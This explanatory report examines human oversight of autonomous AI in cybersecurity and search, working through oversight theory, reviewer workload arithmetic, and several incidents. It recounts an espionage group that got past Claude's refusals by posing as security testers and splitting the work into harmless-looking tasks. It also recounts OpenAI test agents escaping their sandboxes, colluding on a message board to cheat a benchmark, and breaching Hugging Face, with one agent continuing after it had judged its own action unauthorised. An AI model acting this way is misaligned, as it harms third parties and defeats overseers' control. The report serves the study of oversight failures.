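# Human oversight of autonomous AI in security and search: what it can achieve

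## What it means to keep a human in the loop

Human oversight of an automated system means that people monitor the system and intervene when it goes wrong. Computer security and web search both depend on software that acts on its own at large scale. Firewalls block traffic without human approval, and ranking systems decide which pages a search engine shows for each query, and in what order. AI agents are programs built on an AI model that use software tools to carry out many steps toward a goal. They have widened the range of what software does on its own, and both attackers and defenders of networks now use them.

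Many regulators, engineers and managers believe that people must stay in the loop when automated systems attack or defend networks, set security rules or decide what a search engine shows. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people across many fields increasingly regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, and European law requires it for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The reason is that software fails in ways its makers did not foresee, and a person may notice an odd case, a manipulated input or an unfair result that the software misses.

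Others doubt that a person's presence does much. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that just including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, goes further for cyber defence. It argues that however fast software collects and sorts the evidence, a response that waits for a person's decision will be slower than an attacker who has dropped that step. The article cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the mean time between the disclosure of a software vulnerability and its first observed exploitation. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026.

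The same author argues that a reviewer must either redo the system's work, which removes much of the reason for using the system, or not redo it, which removes much of the reason for having a reviewer. This dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because checking an answer often takes less effort than finding it, and the author grants that reviewers do catch errors, including obvious ones that AI is bad at recognising. The tracker's figures measure how fast attackers move, not whether defenders would do better without review.

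Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, an approval step alone is weak evidence that oversight works. Judging it also requires knowing what the reviewer had to check, how much time and information they had, and which faults they caught or missed.

### Three places a person can stand

The phrase "human in the loop" has several origins. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the human in aviation is the operator who must prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons it is the person who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning it is the person whose answers serve as training data. A user who clicks "approve" for an AI agent may be filling all three roles at once. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that each role comes with different information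 and a different delay. A user who approves a high-level plan, for instance, cannot catch a mistake in one of the detailed commands that carry it out.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it or reverse its actions. With pre-set limits, people decide in advance what the system may do without asking, and the limits work even if nobody is watching.

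In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish "in" the loop from "on" the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. A system with a person in the loop takes no action without that person's approval, whereas one with a person on the loop runs to completion unless someone intervenes. Baum and Laux illustrate this with two neighbouring levels on an influential scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before going ahead. The scale treats this as one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux see a change in the kind of role the person has.

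The difference between requiring a person's approval and giving them a veto is whether the system stops or carries on when they don't respond to an alert or request in time. Suppose an AI agent works for a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. At three in the morning, the agent flags an employee's account as stolen. Disabling the account would be containment, which means action that stops an intrusion from spreading. If the agent needs approval and the analyst on duty is busy, the account stays open and a real intruder keeps working. If the analyst has only a veto, the agent disables the account, and if the alert is a false positive (a harmless event wrongly flagged as harmful), an innocent employee cannot log in. The analyst's screen, including its buttons, may look the same under both arrangements.

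Some actions are too quick for a gate or a switch. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. No one can correct the braking while it happens, but people can set its sensitivity and trigger distance beforehand and change them after seeing how the car behaved. They treat this as an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop. They distinguish it from ordinary design because people set the limits for a live system in a particular place of use and can revise them based on experience.

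Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the technology firm Dariel, proposes in IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026) that security teams limit AI agents according to the consequences of their actions. An agent may gather evidence or isolate a single laptop with little or no approval, since staff can easily undo either. It should have less authority over actions that have wider effects, are harder to reverse or change who has access to what, and some actions should be off-limits. He wants business leaders, not only security specialists, to identify the processes that cannot be interrupted. This is a practitioner's working rule, and he offers no measurements to support it.

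Each position has a weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest control and the slowest, and one that turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. A person who monitors needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. A person who sets objectives and reviews only aggregate results can cover a lot of activity but sees harm to individuals late. Pre-set limits cover only what people anticipated when they wrote them. The paper recommends layering the positions by stakes, so that a single system may run freely on small matters, under monitoring on larger ones, and only with approval above some threshold.

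### Rules that people write and rules that software produces

Where a rule came from also affects what an overseer can check. Slankamenac observes that security tools have long acted automatically. Firewalls block traffic, and orchestration tools run playbooks, which are fixed sequences of response steps. People wrote these rules and software applied them. He says generative AI can also read context, combine evidence from different sources and choose between possible actions.

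A security engineer might write a rule that blocks any address after twenty failed logins within a minute. Colleagues can read it before it takes effect, dispute the number twenty and predict most of what it will do. A model analysing an attack in progress might generate its own rule, such as one that blocks all web requests containing a certain pattern. This rule may be just as readable, but no person chose the pattern, and the rule could be in force within seconds. While the attack continues, a reviewer would have to find out whether ordinary customers' requests also match the pattern.

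In search, the difficulty is different. A ranking signal is a property of a page that influences its position in the results. Engineers can write one by hand, for example by moving a page up if its title contains the words of the query. A learned signal comes from training a model. Engineers give the model many queries with results that people judged good or bad, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights until its scores fit those judgements. People choose the examples and the goal, but not the weights. Engineers may have weeks to examine a learned signal before release, but it contains no written rule for them to read. The EDPS notes that the largest language models have billions of parameters and that even experts find their workings hard to interpret.

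So the overseer's work shifts from reading rules to limiting and testing them. People can decide beforehand how many addresses the generated blocking rule may affect, which services it must never block, and how soon it expires. They can test the learned signal by comparing search results with and without it on a set of queries, though the comparison covers only the queries that someone thought to include.

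### When oversight can work

A person can be in the loop without being an effective overseer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes reducing risk as the main aim of oversight and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if they have epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. The paper draws these conditions from philosophical, legal and psychological argument, and presents them as one workable account among several.

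Epistemic access means that the person knows enough about the situation to act well: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would do. It doesn't require perfect knowledge. The Cipher Brief describes a case, not involving AI, in which the people responsible lacked even this minimum. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems, while American "digital escorts" entered the changes for them. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering.

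A person who understands the danger must also be able to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues call this causal power. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone whose stop button does not work or who has only a split second to use a veto. Organisations can also take this power away. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories of support, and their advisers had the formal right to override it. The EDPS recounts that heavy workloads and missing guidelines made overrides difficult, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them.

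Besides attention, self-control requires that a person can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which exhaustion or drugs may prevent. For people who watch screens all day, attention is most at risk. Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight is ineffective when the job is so dull that a normal person's mind must wander. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone, and they faulted Uber's system for doing too little to guard against such distraction.

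Automation bias and approval fatigue both reduce an overseer's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Experimenters have measured it among radiologists, for example. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person approves one routine action after another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it among users of the company's coding agent, who approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A reliable system makes automation bias worse. Sterz and colleagues note that when a machine is nearly always right, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks, and that they can then become careless after a long run without bad consequences.

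Last, the person must want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone the system affects. Malicious reviewers fail this condition, but performance targets can lead others to fail it too. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data against welfare claims and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review under targets that favoured volume over accuracy. A security operations centre that rewards analysts for the number of alerts they close would create a similar incentive.

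Sterz and colleagues equate moral responsibility with having causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so a person who lacks any of these cannot fairly be blamed for what the system did. Gaube and colleagues call the resulting danger an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real means of doing so. Baum and Laux conclude that someone who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but is not an overseer, and that an attentive person on the loop may protect the public better.

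The conditions are easier to use for finding failures than for certifying success. Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. A missing override is easy to see, but only a test can show whether an analyst with a working override, a good display and two minutes per case knows enough.

### How much people can check

Time is the condition that simple arithmetic can address. As an illustration, suppose that a security operations centre receives 10,000 alerts a day and that an analyst needs 5 minutes for each:

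- 10,000 alerts × 5 minutes = 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours of work
- 833 hours ÷ 7 effective hours per analyst = about 119 analysts

All 119 would have to be on duty every day. A team of ten has 70 working hours a day, or about 25 seconds per alert. If they spend five minutes on each alert, they review 840 and leave 9,160 unread. An alert can also take much longer than five minutes. IT-Online quotes Slankamenac as saying that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement. At 45 minutes per alert, the same day's queue would require more than 1,070 people.

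In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this condition "oversight saturation", meaning that agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than reviewers can meaningfully scrutinise. They warn that it can persist unnoticed long before any failure slips through, and that the overseers may meanwhile lose the skill to judge the work. They recommend a maximum load per reviewer, above which the organisation has to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. They also recommend that automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions so that people see only the rest. If such a policy dealt with 95% of the alerts in the illustration, six analysts could read the remaining 500 at five minutes each, but no one would look at any of the other 9,500 unless somebody drew a sample.

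The value of a sample is also a matter of arithmetic. Let *r* be the share of decisions that are faulty and *n* the number of decisions that a reviewer draws at random. Each draw is sound with probability 1 − *r*, so all *n* are sound with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the chance of seeing at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At a fault rate of 0.1%, a sample of 100 decisions has about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one fault, and a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. The table, again an illustration, gives the chances for other fault rates.

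| Share of decisions that are faulty | Chance that a sample of 100 contains a fault | Chance that a sample of 3,000 contains a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 26% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 3% |

Sampling finds common faults but misses rare ones unless the sample is very large. As a rule of thumb, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, reviewers need to sample a number of decisions equal to about three divided by the fault rate. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 decisions therefore requires a sample of about 3,000, and one that occurs once in 100,000 requires about 300,000. At five minutes per decision, even the smaller sample would take 250 hours to review, or about a day's work for 36 analysts.

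These chances are also upper bounds, since they hold only if the reviewer recognises every fault in the sample. A reviewer who recognises half of them has a 78% chance of catching at least one fault in the 3,000, rather than 95%. The EDPS points out that vigilance declines when errors are rare, so recognition is likely to be worst when a sample is also least likely to contain an error. Organisations can measure the problem by planting known errors in the stream and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Reid and colleagues advise. Airport security does something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threat items into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tells the screeners at once whether they spotted them.

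Finding one fault does not correct it or any others. The EDPS notes that sampled review usually happens after the decision has taken effect. People whose cases fall outside the sample get no remedy from it. Sampled review is useful when engineers trace the fault it finds to a cause and change the system. Gaube and colleagues class this as systemic oversight, as distinct from correcting single outputs in real time.

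Reviewers can catch more rare faults by sampling more heavily where the stakes are high or the system reports low confidence, and the EDPS recommends both. This helps only when the faults occur in those cases. Automated systems often fail to detect that a case exceeds their competence, and a fault that the system scores as routine stays among the cases that people sample least. If a fault is both rare and severe, blocking the action or requiring approval for it offers better protection than a larger sample.

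## A 2025 espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found that an espionage group was using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to run a hacking operation. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and described it as sponsored by the Chinese state. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks, more cautiously describes a "likely China nexus". The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

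The attackers did not answer to a regulator, but they still had to decide which steps the software could take alone. The steps at which they chose to wait for a person are therefore some evidence of where a human decision is worth the delay.

### Where the attackers' own people approved the next step

A campaign began when an operator entered a target. Claude then surveyed the target's systems and looked for weaknesses without further guidance, working on several organisations at once. When it confirmed that it could exploit a weakness, it wrote up its findings for a person to review, and the break-in went ahead only after that person approved it. Operators also authorised entry to particularly sensitive systems and the use of stolen credentials to reach other machines in the network. At the end, they decided which data to take out and keep.

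The human attackers made five kinds of decision, including the choice of target. Between approvals, the agent worked alone for hours at a time. At its busiest, the operation sent several requests per second, too fast for anyone to follow the work as it happened.

The 80 to 90% figure thus measures the volume of work, and the operators still made most of the major decisions. Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but does not show the calculation.

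It does give timings for two examples. In one, Claude finds a weakness, prepares the break-in, carries it out after approval and explores the network. In the other, Claude copies a database of user accounts and sorts the contents by value. A person then approves what the group finally takes. If the AI works for *a* minutes and then waits while a person reviews for *h* minutes, the human share of the elapsed time is *h* / (*a* + *h*).

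| Example | AI work | Human review | Lowest human share | Highest human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8% | 14% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4% | 14% |

The lowest share comes from combining the quickest review with the longest AI run, and the highest from combining the slowest review with the shortest run. The midpoints of the ranges give about 4% for the first example and 5% for the second.

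These timings suggest how a small team could handle 30 targets. If reviews never coincided and an operator did nothing else, one person could supervise (*a* + *h*) / *h* operations at once. For the break-in example, that is 26 operations at the midpoints of the time ranges, and 7 with the slowest review and the shortest run. Anthropic does not say how many operators the group had, so this is only an upper limit on what each could have supervised.

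An analyst in a security operations centre has a similar problem under worse conditions, because defenders do not control how many alerts arrive and an intruder can keep working while an alert waits. Attackers choose how many operations to start, and they usually lose only time when a review runs late. An approval step that stops everything until someone answers therefore harms the defender much more than the attacker.

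### Why the attackers kept people in the loop

According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The AI's false claims explain some of the human approvals better than others. Software can check whether a password works by trying it, but the choice of which organisation to spy on, and which of its secrets are worth the risk of exposure, depends on what the group's sponsors want. Anthropic documents the need to check facts. The operators plausibly also wanted to keep command of the campaign, though this is an inference from where they placed the approvals.

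It is harder to tell how well the checks worked. The operators spent 2 to 20 minutes reviewing findings and recommendations that the AI had written, and a reviewer who reads only the system's summary has little chance of noticing what it invented. Anthropic does not say how many false claims the operators caught or missed. The low number of successful intrusions does not settle the question either, because good defences, false leads and Anthropic's intervention could each explain it.

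Later attackers automated part of the checking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Russian-speaking criminal used a workflow that tested whether each of the agents' findings gave working access before adding it to a report. A Chinese-speaking espionage group instructed its agents to supply evidence and tested suspected vulnerabilities on copies of the products in its own laboratory.

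In most of the cyber operations in the 2026 report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Supervision varied between operations. In a Russian espionage operation, the human operator mainly revised the instructions for the automated workflows, which resembles the "anticipatory" oversight that Baum and Laux describe. The Russian-speaking criminal also ran a tool that found and exploited weaknesses in live systems without human supervision. Better automatic checks seem to have reduced the need for people to verify results, but people still chose the targets.

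### What Anthropic could see and stop

The first safeguard, Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, failed. The operators told the model they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they gave it tasks that each looked harmless. The model lacked the context to recognise the attack, much as a human reviewer would if they saw only one command from a long sequence.

Anthropic eventually detected the operation because of its sustained volume of activity. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Its investigators were on the loop, since they could cut the attackers off. They also relied on Claude to analyse the large amount of data.

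The investigation lasted ten days, but the bans began before it ended, so ten days is not the time it took to stop the attack. Anthropic does not give the time between the first misuse and the first ban, which would be a more useful measure. By its own timings, a single run from first scan to a foothold in a network could take as little as an hour, so even quick detection could come after some intrusions had succeeded.

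Banning an account has limited effect. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, so it could not watch what the group did with other tools. It also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions met their goals. A ban leaves in place any back door in a victim's network, which only the victim can remove. Anthropic does not say whether any victims had noticed the intruders before it contacted them.

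Anthropic published little evidence for its account. Its 2025 report names no victims and contains no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that other organisations can look for in their own records. Outsiders therefore have little means of checking the attribution to China, the number of intrusions or the share of work done by AI. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells the model and ends the report by urging security teams to use AI for defence. But the report also includes facts that reflect badly on the company, such as the failure of its safeguards and its model's tendency to invent results. The 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for several of its cases, which other defenders can check.

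### How fast real attacks had become by late 2026

Most published timings of real attacks come from companies that sell AI models or security products. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases for its 2026 report, so the timings do not describe a typical attack. The cases include intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data theft and extortion. In one compromise, attackers went from a single stolen developer credential to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another case, attackers collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate cloud environments in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

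Speed also lets an attacker reuse a method against many targets. The Russian-speaking criminal with the automated tests adapted an approach that had already worked and attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The criminal was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but never did.

Three hours is short, but a person can still act within it. At 45 minutes per alert, the slower pace assumed in the previous section, one analyst could finish four investigations in that time. The analyst may stop the takeover if the alert about the stolen credential is among the first four in the queue. But the attacker finishes first if that alert is fiftieth or arrives when nobody is on duty, which is the main argument for automated containment.

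Preparation has sped up too. Sophos's *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker the security company found inside a customer's network in May 2026. About a dozen AI agents were writing malware and testing it against three security products, including Sophos's own. According to the company, the agents turned weeks of manual work into days, and the attacker later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware. Anthropic reports a similar cycle in the Russian espionage case, where agents rebuilt the group's tools whenever a security product detected them. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", evade detections faster than defenders can write and deploy them.

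PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* summarises reports by Microsoft, the security firm Palo Alto Networks and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). According to these reports, attackers' agents probe systems that are open to the internet, try logins and change tactics when blocked, "sometimes within minutes". That figure is for steps in an attack, so it is not comparable with the three hours that Anthropic gives for a complete takeover.

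The NCSC is a government agency with no product to sell, so its observations are a useful check on the vendors. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors have been attacked with "agentic offensive frameworks". These are packages of AI agents that developers built for authorised security testing and attackers have taken over. The agency finds that they work faster than people without such tools, search more exhaustively, learn at once from failure and cost little to run. It also says that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. For now the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, though later versions may be built for stealth.

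These attacks made some services unavailable and breached some systems, according to the NCSC, quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The size of the increase is less clear, because "marked rise" gives no number. Three weeks earlier, officials had pointed to a surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities but said that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements can be true, since the attacks the agency described later in November used old weaknesses.

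Annual totals do not isolate the effect of AI either. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives the NCSC's figures for attacks of all kinds in the year to August 2026: 1,831 were reported, of which 337 needed the agency's support and 80 were nationally significant. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, but that figure counts accounts on one company's service. A single attacker may have held many of them, and some holders may never have attacked anyone.

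### What models can do on a test network

Tests can measure speed more exactly because the testers control the network and record every run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range modelled on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it without human help, and an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

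Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. A model with a true success rate of *p* has a *p*<sup>12</sup> chance of succeeding in 12 out of 12 runs, which is above 5% for any *p* above about 0.78. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is therefore compatible with a model that fails about one time in five on this range.

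GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that one run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Human experts had spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

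No person approved any step in these runs. The models also formed hypotheses and designed experiments to test them, the kind of checking GTG-1002's operators had to do for Claude in 2025. But AISI had given the models one narrow goal in advance, to take control of the research department's Windows systems, so they never had to decide whom to attack or what was worth stealing.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended, though no login credentials. Help Net Security reports that the range had automated protection on its computers but no security operations centre, and that neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. The test therefore measured how long an attack takes when nobody interferes, not whether an analyst who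 noticed the activity during those 15 hours could have stopped it.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He adds that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

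Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach comparable abilities during 2027. That would weaken the kind of oversight that exposed GTG-1002. Anthropic could detect the group and ban its accounts because every request passed through the company's service. When attackers run a model on their own computers, its developer cannot see the requests or close an account, so detection is left to the organisations under attack. According to Martin, the NCSC already sees attackers combining the new frameworks with cheap open models.

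## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody approved the break-in, whereas the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign had approved each of theirs beforehand. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible about a week after the attack ended.

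The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without some of the safeguards its public products have, so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The limits it set in advance were meant to keep the agents off the open internet and out of contact with one another. Security staff were also on the loop, with monitoring tools that alerted them to suspicious activity.

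The agents reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then used leaked credentials and further flaws to spread through Hugging Face's systems, sharing their discoveries on an improvised message board. They were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

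Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers also counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board in about five days, so a person reading it around the clock would have had about six seconds for each item.

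According to OpenAI, one agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued.

### What people knew and when

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, is the fullest record of events. The table combines it with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

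| Date in 2026 | What people learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After Artifactory crashed, OpenAI's responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
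| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged an intrusion | Hugging Face removed the intruder, replaced credentials and went public on 16 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI had read the disclosure | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by internal accounts | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
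| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It told Hugging Face, blocked the test and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July |

METR's findings support the dates of the attack. The agents started their main message board on the evening of 8 July, began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July and became less active after many of their runs ended on 12 July. METR could not determine why so many runs ended together, and neither account mentions anyone at OpenAI stopping the runs because of the attack.

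METR did not investigate the May incidents or how OpenAI's staff responded to warnings, so the May and June entries depend on OpenAI's own account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and CyberScoop report the 27 June decision, but they take it from OpenAI's report. OpenAI had little reason, though, to invent warnings that it failed to act on.

One team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were getting online, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes more broadly that OpenAI knew. The responders of 27 June also identified the agents' message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the crash of 5 July were unaware of the board and of what the agents' communication meant. Two groups inside the company had therefore seen the central fact, but it did not reach the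 people who decided whether testing could resume.

Those leaders treated the crash as a break-in to a single service. Their team closed the route that the agents had used to gain administrator rights, which removed one flaw but did not change what the agents were trying to do. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times here are UTC), agents reached the internet again by another route, and later that day they had a new board.

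Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 17 July OpenAI still considered itself a possible victim. Two days later, an alert showed that agents were again seizing control of internal systems on OpenAI's own network. Responders investigating the alert found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its records. OpenAI then announced that its models had been behind the intrusion.

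According to the technical report, the alert came at 12:03 on 19 July and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. The responders did not know at first that the alert came from ExploitGym, which made it harder to know what to stop.

### How Hugging Face found the intruder

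Hugging Face uses a system built on a language model to review its security signals and separate those that may matter from the daily noise. According to Hugging Face, this system flagged the July attack by connecting several signals, none of which exposed the attack on its own. Such sorting leaves people with fewer alerts to read, but Hugging Face does not publish how often the system misses an attack or raises a false alarm.

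The intrusion took place over a weekend. According to OpenAI, agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July and had administrator-level access across several groups of servers less than 13 hours later. If an alert had been raised that afternoon but not read until nine on Monday morning, it would have waited about 41 hours, more than three times as long as the agents took to gain that access.

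Hugging Face does not say when its system raised the alert or when a person first read it. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the earlier arrangement was slower or unreliable at weekends. Attacks and automated tests both happen at weekends, and OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday.

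Once responders knew of the break-in, they had to work out what the intruding agents had done. The log held more than 17,000 events. At one minute per event, an optimistic rate used for illustration, one person would need about 283 hours to read it, or about 40 seven-hour working days. Hugging Face instead had AI agents go through the whole log, which rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

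That comparison is the company's own estimate, and the company does not report how many errors the analysis contained. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents for its own investigation and calls them "often-unreliable". Hugging Face's findings did pass one outside check, since OpenAI independently found the same credentials and server address.

The analysis also started late. The responders first sent their logs to leading commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The opposite mistake had occurred in 2025, when GTG-1002's operators got Claude's help by posing as security testers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

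Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost to the refusals. It advises other defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It does not argue against safety filters on hosted models, and it told the providers about the problem.

### Which warnings failed

A warning can fail because no monitor raises it, because nobody reads it, or because someone reads it and judges it harmless. Each failure needs a different fix, since adding monitors does little to help a team that dismisses their alerts.

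From 8 to 13 July, OpenAI's main failure was that it had no warning of the attack. Its timeline lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, although hundreds of agents were attacking another company for part of that time. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but says the software was not running on these evaluations. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted in its reasoning that they were attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized".

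There is no evidence that OpenAI's staff left an alert unread. Responders investigated all three alerts that OpenAI reports. An alert may have gone unread at Hugging Face, given the weekend timing and the later change to paging, but Hugging Face has not said that this happened.

The alert of 27 June is the clearest case of people reading a warning and misjudging it. OpenAI says only that on-call staff advised against stopping the run, so they may not have judged the activity harmless. They may have thought it was contained, or that a hacking test naturally produces network scans. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company published essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether the staff lacked information, lacked time or followed a rule that made continuing the normal choice.

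The late-May sighting fits none of the three descriptions well. People saw the problem, but the leaders who would later have to act on it did not learn of it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, one team had epistemic access and others had causal power, but the company had no dependable way to combine the two.

OpenAI's technical report says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post, published the same day, says that they "should have". Stopping on 27 June would have halted the run two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face. It might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI did stop the run on 5 July and then restarted it without understanding the problem.

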